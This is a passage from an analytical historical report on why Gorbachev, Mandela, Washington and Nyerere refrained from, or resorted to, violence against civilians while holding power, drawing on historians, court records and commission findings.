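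This disagreement matters because refusing force was prudent, and tells us little about Gorbachev's character, if force could not have worked. If it could have, he gave up something he valued. The region's history favours Kramer, at least in the short run, since the 1968 invasion gave Moscow another twenty years of control in Czechoslovakia. But even if the experts were right about the danger to reform, their argument would persuade only someone who cared about reform. A leader who mainly wanted to stay in power could have abandoned *perestroika*, sent in the army and ruled with the hardliners' support. So calculation explains why someone with Gorbachev's goals would avoid force, but not why he had those goals.

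Others stress his dependence on the West. By 1989 Soviet shops were running short of most goods, and Gorbachev's circle increasingly hoped to fill them with Western credits. He also wanted Western leaders' approval. The historian Vladislav Zubok said at the conference recorded by the National Security Archive that these leaders had become Gorbachev's most important reference group, the people on whom he tested his ideas. A massacre in Warsaw or Leipzig would have lost him both the credits and the approval.

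Romania offers a partial test of this reading. In December 1989 Ceaușescu's forces were shooting at demonstrators, and some fired on the Soviet embassy. The American government, among others, said it would welcome Soviet intervention. The West was therefore unlikely to punish Gorbachev for sending troops, yet he did not seriously raise the possibility when the Politburo met to discuss the crisis. That suggests that by then he was following a general rule against intervention rather than asking each time what the West would think. But the test is weak, because the troops would have been fighting a dictator he disliked, and he had little to gain by risking Soviet lives when the Romanians were already overthrowing Ceaușescu.

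The least flattering reading is that Gorbachev misjudged what would happen. He and his advisers did not question socialism during his first five years, and Savranskaya suggests that democratic socialism appealed to them so much that they found it hard to imagine other peoples rejecting it. Kramer likewise writes that Gorbachev neither wanted nor expected the bloc to end. Misjudgment can explain why he took such risks in 1988, but not why he passed up plenty of chances to correct the mistake by force after August 1989, when a government led by Solidarity had taken office in Warsaw and reformed communists were clearly losing.

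Soviet officers such as Akhromeev thought Gorbachev was careless with what earlier generations had won. Vladimir Bukovsky, a dissident who copied secret party files in the early 1990s, criticized him from the other side, arguing that the reforms were meant to save the communist system rather than to free anyone. Bukovsky was largely right about the original aim, to judge by what Gorbachev told his colleagues in 1985 and 1986. But this makes his refusal to use force in Eastern Europe more impressive, because he wanted to save the system and still did not fire on the people who were bringing it down there.

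Calculation and the hope for a reformed socialism probably account for Gorbachev's decision of early 1989, and the wish for Western help reinforced it. These motives explain less well why he kept to it as the results grew worse for him, and aversion to bloodshed is the most natural explanation for that. But force in Eastern Europe was never useful to him without serious drawbacks, so aversion was never his only reason for restraint. The Soviet republics come closer to testing whether aversion alone would have restrained him.

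### The killings in the Soviet republics

In December 1986 Moscow dismissed the veteran Kazakh who led the party in Kazakhstan and replaced him with Gennady Kolbin, a Russian with no ties to the republic. Thousands of young Kazakhs protested in the capital, Alma-Ata. Police, cadets and interior ministry troops broke up the crowd with truncheons, dogs and entrenching spades. The authorities admitted to two or three deaths. Later claims are well above a hundred, but nobody has established a reliable figure. Gorbachev was responsible for the appointment that set off the protest. No order from him to kill has come to light, but he showed little sign of regret. The courts punished demonstrators rather than the men who had beaten them, and in 1987 the party leadership in Moscow blamed the unrest on Kazakh nationalism.

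Gorbachev had publicly renounced force abroad by the time of the next killings. On the night of 8 April 1989, troops used gas and entrenching spades to clear a large pro-independence demonstration from the centre of Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia. Nineteen people died, most of them women, and nearly 300 were injured. Kramer concludes that local officials acted without Gorbachev's authorisation and against his expressed wishes. Savranskaya writes that Jumber Patiashvili, the Georgian party leader, gave the order. Gorbachev had been in London for much of that week. He and Shevardnadze both said that Gorbachev asked for a peaceful settlement when he returned, and that Patiashvili assured them he had things under control.

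Kramer writes that Gorbachev promptly disavowed and condemned the operation, whereas Savranskaya thinks he failed to condemn it decisively and so invited the suspicion that he had been complicit. The violence ended quickly because the troops had cleared the square and the deaths had caused a scandal across the country. Patiashvili resigned within days. The newly elected Congress of People's Deputies opened an investigation, which no Soviet parliament had dared to do after any earlier massacre. Its commission blamed Georgian party leaders and army commanders and criticised senior officials in Moscow, but Soviet prosecutors brought no soldier to trial.

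About a month after Tbilisi, Gorbachev told the Politburo that force against the Soviet people was out of the question. Eight months later he approved it in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan. Azerbaijanis and Armenians were then in conflict over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh. In mid-January 1990 mobs in Baku murdered about 90 Armenians, while thousands of interior ministry troops already in the city did little to protect them. Gorbachev then declared a state of emergency, and on the night of 19 January the army forced its way past barricades into the city, firing on people in the streets, in cars and in their homes. About 130 to 150 civilians died. An explosion had put the television station off the air that evening, so many residents learned of the emergency only after the shooting had begun.

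Yazov acknowledged within days that the troops had gone into Baku to break the power of the Azerbaijani Popular Front, a nationalist movement that was close to taking over the republic. Supporters of the operation could point to the murdered Armenians and to armed men on the barricades, but the worst of the pogrom was over by the time the army arrived, and most of the surviving Armenians had fled. There is no known order from Gorbachev to fire on civilians, but he had signed a decree that sent a large army into a hostile city at night, and he could foresee what might happen. In this case, the killing died down because the army had taken control of the city and the Popular Front could no longer resist. Azerbaijani officials and relatives of the dead have long held Gorbachev responsible, but no court has tried him or his ministers for Baku.

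Gorbachev's part in the Lithuanian killings is the least clear. Lithuania had declared independence in March 1990, and Gorbachev responded with an economic blockade. On 10 January 1991 he demanded that its parliament restore the Soviet constitution at once. A "salvation committee" of pro-Moscow communists then claimed power, and early on 13 January soldiers and a special unit of the KGB, the Soviet security service, stormed the television tower in the capital, Vilnius. Fourteen civilians died and hundreds were injured. A week later special police loyal to Moscow attacked Latvia's interior ministry in Riga, and five people died.

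Gorbachev said he learned of the Vilnius attack only afterwards, and his ministers blamed the local commander. No written order from him has surfaced, and mediators from Moscow were still on their way to Lithuania when the shooting began. But the attack involved an elite KGB unit from Moscow, which a garrison commander could not have summoned on his own authority. Yazov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, may have acted on their own, hoping Gorbachev would accept the result. Gorbachev may also have given them general approval and preferred not to know the details. Either way, his ultimatum of 10 January makes it hard to treat him as a bystander.

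Lithuanian courts have gone further than any others in prosecuting the killings. In 1999 a court in Vilnius convicted two leaders of the pro-Moscow communists, and in 2019 another convicted 67 people, nearly all of them in absentia, of war crimes or crimes against humanity. Yazov, one of the 67, was sentenced to ten years in prison. The judges had wanted to question Gorbachev as a witness, but Russia refused to cooperate. Relatives of the victims sued him in January 2022, and he died that August.

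Vilnius differs from Baku because the operation stopped before it achieved its aim. Tens of thousands of unarmed people had surrounded the Lithuanian parliament, and soldiers could hardly have taken it without killing many of them. Boris Yeltsin, then leader of the Russian republic, urged Russian soldiers not to act against civilians. Huge crowds marched in Moscow, and Western governments threatened to withhold aid. Gorbachev expressed regret and said on 22 January that the events in Vilnius and Riga did not represent his policy. All four motives discussed above would have given him reason to retreat, so his retreat doesn't show which mattered most.

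### Why the rule did not hold at home

By the better-supported counts, state forces killed somewhat fewer than 200 civilians in these five cities. Even with the highest common claims for Alma-Ata, the total would be far below Perkoski and Chenoweth's threshold of 1,000. Soldiers did shoot in Baku and Vilnius, which makes it more likely that the army would have obeyed an order to shoot in Eastern Europe. The deaths also rule out the idea that Gorbachev objected absolutely to using force against civilians.

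One reason is that Gorbachev could imagine the Soviet Union without Poland but not without Lithuania or Azerbaijan. Savranskaya argues that once independence movements had spread through the republics, his overriding concern was keeping the country together, and Eastern Europe came second. Zubok found the same priority in the Politburo papers, which from the end of 1988 contain long debates on how to preserve what Gorbachev called the core of the empire. This counts against him in one respect, since it suggests that he let the allied states go partly because he cared less about them.

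He also misunderstood nationalism. In December 1988 he asked Chernyaev whether the Baltic peoples really wanted to leave. Chernyaev said he believed they did, and Gorbachev answered that they would perish if they cut themselves off from the rest of the Union. Chernyaev called this self-delusion in his diary. Because Gorbachev expected persuasion and economic self-interest to hold the country together, he seems to have had no settled plan for what to do if they failed, and he improvised when a crisis came. Neither Savranskaya nor Kramer describes any review for the republics like the one Zagladin had started for Eastern Europe, with its written advice and its agreement in advance.

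The chain of command also differed. Soviet troops would not have marched into Warsaw or Budapest without a decision at the top, so Gorbachev could prevent it by not giving the order. In the republics, party bosses, generals and KGB officers already had forces at hand and strong reasons of their own to use them. To prevent violence there, Gorbachev had to watch these people, clearly forbid them to use force and punish those who disobeyed, but he did little of this. After Vilnius he kept Yazov and Kryuchkov in their posts, and seven months later both joined the coup against him.

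## What did Mandela refrain from, and what held him back?

Nelson Mandela was not a pacifist. In 1961 he helped to found Umkhonto we Sizwe ("Spear of the Nation"), a sabotage group that grew into the armed wing of the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against white rule in South Africa. In 1985 he turned down an offer of release from prison because it required him to renounce violence. But he refrained from waging a race war before the election of April 1994 and from taking revenge after it. Before the election he led a mass movement with few weapons, and afterwards he was president of a state whose army had spent decades fighting his side. Gorbachev's army would probably have obeyed him, but it is much less clear that Mandela could have ordered a massacre.

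### Sabotage, and the refusal of 1985

At the Rivonia trial, Mandela faced a possible death sentence for sabotage. In his statement from the dock, *I Am Prepared to Die* (1964), he admitted planning sabotage and gave two reasons. He said the government had closed every lawful way of opposing white supremacy, so Africans could only submit or fight. He also believed that violence was coming whatever the ANC's leaders did. Thirty-nine Africans had died in local disturbances since 1957, and small groups in the towns were making their own plans for violence. Unless someone controlled Africans' anger, he expected terrorism that would create more bitterness between the races than war would.

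Mandela listed four forms of violence open to the movement: sabotage, guerrilla warfare, terrorism and open revolution. Umkhonto chose sabotage and meant to exhaust it before deciding on anything else. Because South Africa depended on foreign capital and trade, Umkhonto expected attacks on power stations, railways and telephone lines to scare investors away until the economic damage made white voters reconsider. Members had strict orders not to injure or kill anyone, and could not carry weapons on operations. Mandela held back partly because he feared that a war between black and white would leave scars for much longer than the war between the British and the Boers, which the country had needed more than fifty years to get over.

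Mandela did not rule out war if sabotage failed. In 1962 he prepared for it by touring Africa to arrange military training for recruits, taking a course himself, and reading Clausewitz, Mao and Che Guevara.

Mandela faced a possible death sentence, so he had every reason to sound moderate in court, and one of his claims was probably untrue. He said that he had never belonged to the Communist Party, but the party announced after his death in 2013 that he had sat on its central committee. The historian Paul Landau argues in *Spear* (2022) that Mandela and his comrades took revolutionary war more seriously than he admitted in court. Mandela's claim that Umkhonto's members were ordered not to kill is better supported. He said that two witnesses, known as Mr X and Mr Z, had mentioned the orders in their testimony. Umkhonto's first targets were empty buildings and power stations.

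By 1985 Umkhonto was no longer so careful to avoid deaths. Its 1983 car bomb outside the air force headquarters in Pretoria had killed 19 people, including civilians. In January 1985 President P. W. Botha offered Mandela his freedom if he unconditionally rejected violence as a political weapon. Mandela's daughter Zinzi read his answer to a crowd in Soweto. Mandela (1985) called himself "not a violent man", recalled that three earlier prime ministers had ignored requests for talks, and told Botha to renounce violence first. According to South African History Online, eighteen other prisoners accepted the same offer, including Denis Goldberg, whom the Rivonia court had convicted with Mandela. The Los Angeles Times' *Mandela Sent Back to Jail in S. Africa* reported Mandela's explanation that accepting would have meant repudiating the young guerrillas who had followed him into the armed struggle.

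He spent five more years in prison after the refusal. It is good evidence that he put the cause above his own freedom, but it is no evidence that he disliked violence. It also made a campaign that was by then killing bystanders somewhat easier to defend.

### Close to civil war, 1990 to 1994

In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC and released Mandela, and in August the ANC suspended its armed struggle. The killing then got much worse. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission later investigated the period's political crimes. Its *Political Violence in the Era of Negotiations and Transition, 1990-1994* cites an estimate of some 14,000 political deaths between mid-1990 and the election. Another chapter of its *TRC Final Report* puts the total for 1990 to 1994 at about 15,000, compared with 3,500 in the five years before. Human Rights Watch noted at the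 time that the vast majority of the victims were black.

Much of the violence was between supporters of the ANC and of Inkatha, a mainly Zulu party led by Mangosuthu Buthelezi. Many people suspected that a "third force" inside the security services was inciting it to wreck the negotiations. Richard Goldstone, the judge De Klerk appointed to investigate, at first found no evidence of this, but in March 1994 he alleged that police were arming Inkatha.

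The ANC's side killed people too. The commission concluded that self-defence units in ANC strongholds had contributed to the escalation. In its figures for the region around Johannesburg and Pretoria, the commission attributed between twenty and forty killings a year to the ANC until 1994. The number it attributed to Inkatha rose suddenly in 1990 and peaked in 1993. These figures probably understate the ANC's share, because Inkatha members who had suffered violence were less likely to testify. Mandela therefore led one side in a low-level war, and his restraint consisted of trying to keep it from becoming a full-scale war.

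The first severe test came on 17 June 1992, when about 200 men from a migrant workers' hostel killed more than 40 people in the township of Boipatong. Witnesses said police vehicles had brought the attackers. The commission's report accepted this, but its amnesty committee later did not. When Mandela visited a few days after the killings, people shouted "Give us arms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *On the Brink* (1992). South African History Online's *Boipatong massacre 17 June 1992* quotes him telling them that "we are no longer dealing with human beings but animals", and leaders elsewhere have said similar things shortly before massacres.

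Mandela suspended the talks and asked the United Nations to step in, but he did not hand out arms. The ANC went ahead with its campaign of strikes and demonstrations. The Los Angeles Times' *ANC Issues Demands for Resuming S. Africa Talks* reported that Mandela also said the ANC would review its position if the government met its most important demands. Raymond Suttner, a member of the ANC's executive, told the paper that breaking off the talks was the surest way to get back to negotiations in the long run. The political scientist Tom Lodge said in the same article that the ANC was "not in charge of its rank and file", some of whom had been burning cars on the highways. A leader in that position might lose his followers if he only told them to be calm, and the break gave them something to do with their anger.

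The campaign was still dangerous. On 7 September about 80,000 people marched on Bisho, the capital of Ciskei, one of the nominally self-governing homelands that the apartheid government had created for Africans. When they tried to cross the army's lines, soldiers opened fire, and 29 people died, by the Nelson Mandela Foundation's count. An article in the New Statesman argued that Bisho had frightened both Mandela and De Klerk into drawing back. It described a stalemate in which the government could no longer suppress its opponents and they could not overthrow it. Within weeks the two leaders had agreed to resume talks.

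On 10 April 1993 a white anticommunist, Janusz Waluś, shot Chris Hani outside his home. Hani led the Communist Party, had commanded Umkhonto, and was a hero to young militants. According to the Aspen Institute's *The End of the Rainbow Nation Myth*, he had also questioned the decision to suspend the armed struggle. Mandela had therefore heard the case for force from a senior colleague.

Mandela spoke on state television that night and again three days later. In the second broadcast, *Address to the nation following the murder of Chris Hani* (1993), he contrasted the white man who had killed Hani with the Afrikaner woman who had risked her life to help catch him. He told the country that indiscipline would help the assassins, asked the young in particular to act with wisdom, and warned of "another Angola", which had been in civil war for most of two decades. He also used the crisis to press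 for an election, demanding a date at Hani's funeral, where he said that the ANC wanted peace but were not pacifists. By 1 June the negotiators had settled on 27 April 1994.

People died in rioting after the murder, but the war that many expected did not come. Mandela deserves a good deal of the credit. Restraint served his interests as well as his principles, though, because he was about to win an election that a war would probably have cancelled.

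### The general and the guards

The most serious military threat came from General Constand Viljoen, a former head of the South African army who led a coalition of right-wing Afrikaners. He wanted a separate Afrikaner state and believed he could raise tens of thousands of trained men. From August 1993 Mandela met him in secret. By Viljoen's account, Mandela admitted that the ANC could not beat him in battle, but said Viljoen could not win either, because he could not kill them all and the rest of the world would side with the ANC.

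Mandela agreed to keep discussing an Afrikaner state, an idea most of his own supporters hated. Viljoen gave up on war after a fiasco in March 1994, when his men went to rescue the ruler of Bophuthatswana, another homeland. Neo-Nazi volunteers also turned up and shot at black bystanders, and the homeland's own forces mutinied. Viljoen then took his followers into the election. In return he got a council to study an Afrikaner state, which never led to one. Mandela had offered him a way out that conceded little, but Viljoen accepted it only after his military failure.

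Two weeks later, on 28 March, thousands of Inkatha supporters marched through Johannesburg, and guards at Shell House, the headquarters of Mandela's ANC, opened fire on them. At least eight people died outside the building and others died elsewhere in the city. In June 1995 Mandela told the Senate that he had ordered the guards to defend the building even if they had to kill people. In 1997 an inquest judge found that the marchers had not been attacking the building and that the shooting was unjustified.

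Shell House is the closest Mandela is known to have come to ordering killings himself. In his defence, he had reason to expect an attack at a time when there were hundreds of political murders a month, and his order was to protect the people inside. He also admitted publicly that he gave it, while Gorbachev never made a comparable admission about Baku or Vilnius. But his guards obeyed, the threat was smaller than they thought, and people died as a result. Mandela accepted killing in defence of his movement, and he could misjudge when it was necessary.

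### What he did as president

The ANC won 63 percent of the vote in April 1994, and Mandela took office on 10 May. His best-known alternative to revenge was the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which began work in 1996 under Archbishop Desmond Tutu. Its amnesty committee could free people from prosecution and civil claims. Applicants had to show that their crime had a political objective and took place between March 1960 and May 1994. They also had to disclose everything relevant about it, but they did not have to apologize.

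Anyone who stayed silent or lied remained open to prosecution. The threat was credible because in 1996 a court had sentenced Eugene de Kock, who ran a police death squad, to two life terms. Around 7,100 people applied for amnesty, and the committee refused most of them, largely because they were prisoners whose crimes were not political. In 1999 it refused Hani's killers, partly because they had not told the whole truth.

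The amnesty owed more to negotiation and less to Mandela's generosity than his admirers sometimes suggest. Negotiators promised it in the interim constitution of 1993, when the ANC needed the security forces to let the election happen. Tutu later wrote that the security forces would have wrecked the settlement if they had expected Nuremberg-style trials. Families of murdered activists, including Steve Biko's, challenged the amnesty law because it took away their right to sue, and lost. Prosecutors then pursued few of the cases in which people had not received amnesty. In 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa set up an inquiry into whether earlier ANC governments had blocked those cases.

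Mandela's personal commitment is easier to see in October 1998, when the commission's main report was ready. The report held his own party, the ANC, responsible for killing civilians and for torture and executions in its camps in exile. The ANC went to court to stop publication and lost, but Mandela accepted the report.

He also obeyed the courts. In 1995 the Western Cape, run by De Klerk's National Party, changed the membership of a committee so that the province's plan for Cape Town's municipal boundaries would pass. Parliament had given the president power to amend the relevant law by proclamation, and Mandela issued two proclamations that undid the change. In *Executive Council of the Western Cape Legislature and Others v President* (1995), the Constitutional Court of South Africa held unanimously that Parliament could not give him that power. By nine votes to two, it also held that no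 other part of the constitution made his proclamations valid. Parliamentary committees had approved them, but the court said it could not decide constitutional cases based on whether a president had acted in good faith.

Local elections were five weeks away when the court ruled. According to We the People SA's *The Powers of the President*, Mandela told the press within an hour that he accepted the ruling, and he asked the public to respect it. This set a useful precedent, but he gave up little by doing it. Parliament could fix the law, and the court's president, Arthur Chaskalson, had been one of his lawyers at the Rivonia trial.

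In a later case over rugby, Mandela obeyed a more demanding court order. In 1997 he appointed a commission of inquiry into the rugby union, which critics accused of doing too little for black players. The union sued, and a judge appointed under apartheid ordered Mandela to testify about his decision. The judge refused a request from Mandela's lawyers to withdraw the order. Although the order was humiliating, Mandela appeared on 19 and 20 March 1998, and his cross-examination fills 150 pages of the record. The judge struck down the inquiry and complained that Mandela had answered back and used the court for political rhetoric, according to South African History Online. In *President v South African Rugby Football Union* (1999), the Constitutional Court reversed the decision and found that the judge should never have made him appear.

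Neither case involved violence, and no known evidence shows that a court or minister stopped Mandela from using it. The cases suggest, however, that he would have obeyed a court that tried to stop him.

Mandela left after one term, although the 1996 constitution allowed two and he would have won again easily. He handed the leadership of the ANC to Thabo Mbeki in December 1997 and the presidency in June 1999, a month before he turned 81. A few other founding leaders have also left on time, and his age makes his departure less surprising than some of theirs. But his short time in office limits what his record can prove. Robert Mugabe also began with a celebrated offer of reconciliation to whites. Kim found that the risk of mass killing under revolutionary leaders rises again after about ten years, and Mandela governed for five.

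### Lesotho and the economy

In September 1998 about 600 South African soldiers entered Lesotho, a small kingdom surrounded by South Africa, after its prime minister asked for help against mutinous soldiers and opposition protests over a disputed election. The troops met more resistance than they expected, dozens of people died, and looters burned much of the centre of the capital. Sixteen of the dead were Lesotho soldiers at a dam that supplies water to the Johannesburg area, so the South African government was probably protecting its own interests as well as Lesotho's. Mandela was abroad, so Buthelezi, whom he had brought into the cabinet, gave the order as acting president. Mandela had agreed to it and defended it afterwards. An elected government had invited the troops, and the death toll was far below any threshold for mass killing, but the operation was badly planned and Mandela shares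 the responsibility.

A broader objection is that whites kept their wealth while most black South Africans stayed poor. At the Rivonia trial, Mandela himself had argued that the state had to nationalise the mines, banks and monopoly industries because one race owned them, and that racial domination would otherwise continue even after Africans could vote. In 1992 he dropped nationalisation, and from 1996 his government followed a cautious programme of low deficits and open markets. The government brought water, electricity and houses to millions of people. But it had promised to transfer 30 percent of white-owned farmland within five years, and it transferred about 1 percent.

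The political theorist Mahmood Mamdani has argued that the commission helped hide this failure. It focused on crimes by individual policemen and activists, so it gave little attention to the forced removals and pass laws that harmed millions, or to the whites who gained from them.

Much of this criticism is fair. Poor black people bore much of the burden of a settlement that reassured soldiers and investors. But Mandela might not have done much better by force, since seizing property on a large scale would have driven away investors and perhaps revived the threat of war. He did not try force, which is what matters for the sceptics' argument. When his programme ran into obstacles, he gave up parts of it, unlike the disappointed revolutionaries who, according to Kim, turn to killing late in their rule.

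### Could he have ordered mass violence?

Before 1994 Mandela had several thousand trained fighters, armed township units and crowds who were asking for guns. They could not have beaten the state's army, and the ANC could not fully control them, but starting a civil war takes much less control than conducting one. Mandela could probably have started one after Hani's murder if he had given a different speech or stayed silent.

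After the election Mandela formally commanded a large army, but many of its senior officers had served apartheid. In December 1992 General Pierre Steyn had told De Klerk that military units were involved in illegal activities, probably including attacks on train passengers. De Klerk then asked three senior generals to list the officers he should act against. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission records that they left themselves off the list, although Steyn's report had recommended action against them. One of the three, Georg Meiring, commanded the national army for the first four years of Mandela's presidency. It is hard to imagine him obeying an ANC president's order to massacre white civilians.

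A campaign against Inkatha is a little easier to imagine, and Mandela had a motive for one. Political killing continued after the election, mainly in KwaZulu/Natal, Inkatha's stronghold. The province accounted for 89 percent of the country's political deaths in 1995, according to *A Crime Against Humanity*, a collection edited by Max Coleman. Some of the security forces had been Inkatha's allies, so Mandela could not have counted on them there either, but he could have armed the ANC's supporters in the province. Instead he kept Buthelezi in the cabinet, and the killing slowly declined.

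Mandela therefore only partly meets the test of means. He could probably have set off mass violence in 1993, but he probably never had the power to order and direct it.

### What held him back

Military weakness explains much of Mandela's restraint. He said at Rivonia that a rebellion would give the government limitless opportunities to slaughter Africans, and he told Viljoen much the same about the balance of forces thirty years later. Weakness gave him a reason not to start a war, whatever he thought of whites. It explains less about his presidency, when the danger of a coup was fading. In 1998 Siphiwe Nyanda, a former Umkhonto commander, replaced Meiring as head of the army, and Mandela's policy towards whites did not change. But he had only a year left in office, so this is limited evidence that his restraint did not depend on weakness.

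The economy constrained Mandela, and he understood this unusually well because he had tried to use it against the apartheid government. The sabotage campaign of 1961 relied on scaring away foreign investors. As president, he needed those same investors, along with white managers, farmers and civil servants. That need could explain most of his economic caution and some of his courtesy towards his old enemies.

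The negotiated constitution also limited Mandela's power by giving the National Party seats in his cabinet. He did not become harsher after the party left in mid-1996, which suggests that its presence had not been holding him back. But the courts and the bill of rights remained, so he never governed without institutional limits.

The ANC's own tradition restrained Mandela most in 1961, when he was among those pressing to abandon nonviolence. The ANC agreed only to stop disapproving of "properly controlled violence". Mandela promised to keep Umkhonto under the ANC's political guidance, and he gave the ANC's heritage of nonviolence as one reason for choosing sabotage. By 1998, when the ANC tried to block the commission's report, Mandela was more restrained than the movement.

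The remaining explanation is conviction. In 1964 Mandela told a white judge that "South Africa belongs to all the people who live in it", and his conduct in the 1990s largely fits those words. He sometimes did more than prudence required, as when he accepted the commission's findings against the ANC. But he never had the chance to get something he badly wanted by killing his opponents safely. Weakness and self-interest would probably have kept him from starting a war. They explain less well why he worked so hard to stop other people from starting one, and conviction probably made the difference there.

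## Why did some founding leaders leave office on time?

Mandela left after one term although the constitution allowed him two. George Washington declined a third term as president of the United States when no law prevented him from serving one, and Julius Nyerere gave up the presidency of Tanzania after more than two decades in power. These are three different acts, though people call them all "leaving on time", and none of them shows how a leader treated people while in office. Admirers nonetheless often cite such departures as proof that an idealist can be trusted with power.

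### Three ways to leave

A leader who obeys a legal term limit leaves office on a date known years in advance. Rivals can wait for that date, so they have less reason to rebel, and the leader has less reason to crush them. Breaking the limit can lead to killing. When President Pierre Nkurunziza of Burundi sought a third term in 2015, protests and a failed coup followed, and judges at the International Criminal Court later estimated that about 1,200 people died in the repression. *The Advantages*, a research summary from the Scholars Strategy Network, reports that disputes over term limits in Africa have led to prolonged conflict in a significant minority of cases.

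We can learn more about a leader from his departure when no term limit forces him out. But leaders who leave this way usually hand over to an ally, so they don't have to give up their programme when they leave office.

Accepting electoral defeat is harder, because an opponent takes over the army, the police and the secret files. Mathieu Kérékou, who had seized power in Benin in 1972 and declared it a Marxist-Leninist state, lost an election in 1991 and left office. Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua had accepted defeat a year earlier. A leader who has just lost has a strong motive for violence and often has soldiers who would still obey him, so accepting defeat comes closest to restraint as this report defines it.

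Mexico shows that leaving office on time proves little about how a leader governed. One party, the PRI, ruled the country for over seventy years, and each of its presidents left after a single term. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that the one-term limit kept ambitious politicians loyal, since each could hope for a turn as president. In October 1968, when Gustavo Díaz Ordaz was president, troops fired on a student demonstration at Tlatelolco in Mexico City. Estimates of the dead range from a few dozen to about three hundred. Díaz Ordaz left office on schedule two years later.

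Leaving on time could still prevent some killing. Many of the mass killings in Kim's data on revolutionary leaders began after the leader had ruled for at least ten years, so a limit of two five-year terms would have removed those leaders first, though their successors might not have behaved better.

### Washington and the unpaid army

By early 1783 the American war of independence was nearly over, and the officers camped near Newburgh, New York, had gone months without pay. Congress had promised them pensions but had no power to tax. In March Major John Armstrong, an aide to General Horatio Gates, wrote an anonymous address urging the officers to withdraw into the wilderness and leave the country undefended if the war went on or, if peace came, to keep their weapons until Congress paid.

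Washington cancelled the anonymous writer's meeting, reported the papers to Congress in a letter now headed *To the President of Congress*, and called his own meeting for 15 March. His speech survives as *George Washington's Newburgh Address, March 15, 1783*. He called the choice between deserting the country and attacking it shocking, and said both plans were physically impossible, though he declined to explain why. He warned against anyone who would "open the flood Gates of Civil discord" and drown the country in blood, and he promised to press the officers' claims as far as his duty to the civil authorities allowed. According to witnesses, he then put on spectacles to read a letter aloud and remarked that he had grown nearly blind in his country's service, which moved some officers to tears. The officers voted to trust Congress.

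Three days later, in the *Letter from George Washington to Joseph Jones*, he told Jones, a member of Congress, that calm had returned but that the officers would not wait much longer. So he refused to lead a revolt but was willing to use the fear of one to press Congress. Within days Congress replaced the pensions with five years' full pay, in certificates that many officers later sold for a fraction of their face value. On 23 December Washington resigned his commission before Congress at Annapolis and went home to his plantation, Mount Vernon.

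Historians disagree about how close the officers came to a coup, and some think that politicians who wanted a national tax encouraged the scare. A coup also need not have led to a massacre. But Washington had the prestige to lead one, and a colonel, Lewis Nicola, had suggested a year earlier that he become king. Washington was more clearly offered power, and more clearly refused it, than most of the leaders people compare him with, though it is less clear that he wanted it.

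### Why he declined a third term

The constitution of 1787 set no limit on how often a president could be re-elected, and Washington approved of that. He wrote to Lafayette in 1788 that he saw no sense in barring the country from the services of the man best able to help it in an emergency. He hoped to retire in 1792 and asked James Madison to draft a farewell, but his advisers persuaded him to serve again.

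The reasons George Washington gave in his Farewell Address of September 1796 were mostly personal. He was 64 and felt his age, he had long wanted to go home, and he believed the country's affairs no longer required him to put duty first. In private he also told Alexander Hamilton that he was tired of being abused in the newspapers by "infamous scribblers". Historians often add that he did not want to die in office because that would make the presidency look like a post for life. Later generations read a two-term principle into his example, though he did not claim that two terms were enough for anyone.

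In 1794, as president, George Washington raised nearly 13,000 militiamen against farmers in western Pennsylvania who were violently resisting a tax on whiskey. The rebels dispersed before any battle, and he pardoned the two men convicted of treason.

### Whom Washington's restraint left out

Washington had dealt differently with the Iroquois in 1779. Four of the six Iroquois nations had largely sided with Britain, and in 1778 their warriors and British forces had raided frontier settlements in New York and Pennsylvania, killing civilians. Washington sent General John Sullivan into their country with orders for "the total destruction and devastation of their settlements". He told Sullivan to ruin the crops, take prisoners of every age and sex, and listen to no peace offer until the settlements were gone.

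*The 1779 Invasion of Iroquoia* (DiSanto, 2025) follows the campaign through the soldiers' journals. The soldiers describe orchards, log houses with glass windows, and cornfields of a hundred acres or more, nearly all of which they burned or cut down. When Oneida allies asked Sullivan to spare the Cayuga, who wanted peace, a council of officers refused and sent five hundred men to destroy the Cayuga towns. At the end, Sullivan reported destroying forty towns and at least 160,000 bushels of corn.

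Few Iroquois died in combat. Mount Vernon's *Battle of Newtown*, a page from the museum at Washington's estate, counts seventeen dead on the British and Iroquois side in the campaign's largest battle. Some soldiers went beyond their orders. One officer's journal describes men who shut an old woman and a disabled young man in a house and burned it down, although their colonel had ordered that nobody hurt them. But most of the harm came from hunger, which was part of the plan. The Iroquois fled to the British fort at Niagara, where many died of cold and starvation that winter. DiSanto gives estimates from hundreds to thousands and notes that other historians think the highest are too high. If the higher figures are roughly right, the campaign passes Perkoski and Chenoweth's threshold of 1,000 civilian deaths.

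Washington also held people in slavery all his adult life. In 1799 there were 317 enslaved people at Mount Vernon, 123 of whom he owned outright. While he was president in Philadelphia, he sent his enslaved servants out of Pennsylvania every few months, because a state law would have freed any who stayed six months. One of them, Ona Judge, escaped in May 1796. That autumn, while newspapers were reprinting his Farewell Address, he was trying to get her back. In his will he ordered that the people he owned be freed, but only after his wife's death. She freed them early, in January 1801.

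At Newburgh, Washington worried about the army turning on its own country, but he did not see the Iroquois or the people he enslaved as equal members of that country. His willingness to give up power is evidence of how he treated fellow citizens, but not of how he treated people outside that group. Anyone choosing a person to hold great power over everyone should want to know both.

### Nyerere's villages, and Senghor

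Nyerere led Tanganyika to independence in 1961 and later united it with Zanzibar to form Tanzania. He was a schoolteacher who lived modestly and wanted a socialism based on the extended family, which he called *ujamaa*. He also faced very few limits on his power. From 1965 his party was the only legal one, and he once remarked that the constitution gave him enough power to be a dictator. A 1962 law let him detain anyone he judged dangerous indefinitely and without trial, and barred the courts from reviewing his decision. He used it against opponents, trade unionists and suspected plotters throughout his rule.

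Nyerere had hoped that peasants would move into *ujamaa* villages voluntarily, but after six years of persuasion most had not. In November 1973 he ordered everyone to live in villages by the end of 1976. Officials and militia moved at least five million people, about a third of the population, and in places burned their old houses to stop them going back. Many of the new sites had poor soil or too little water, and the upheaval made a food shortage worse.

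Nyerere falls outside Kim's sample, but he closely resembles Kim's disappointed revolutionaries. Twelve years into his rule, he was ready to use the state to start again. But he did not treat resistance as treason and kill the people who resisted. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott attributes the campaign's relative mildness partly to the state's weakness and its unwillingness to use Stalin's methods, and partly to peasants' skill at evading orders. Nyerere deserves credit for the unwillingness, but it is hard to say how much because the state was also weak.

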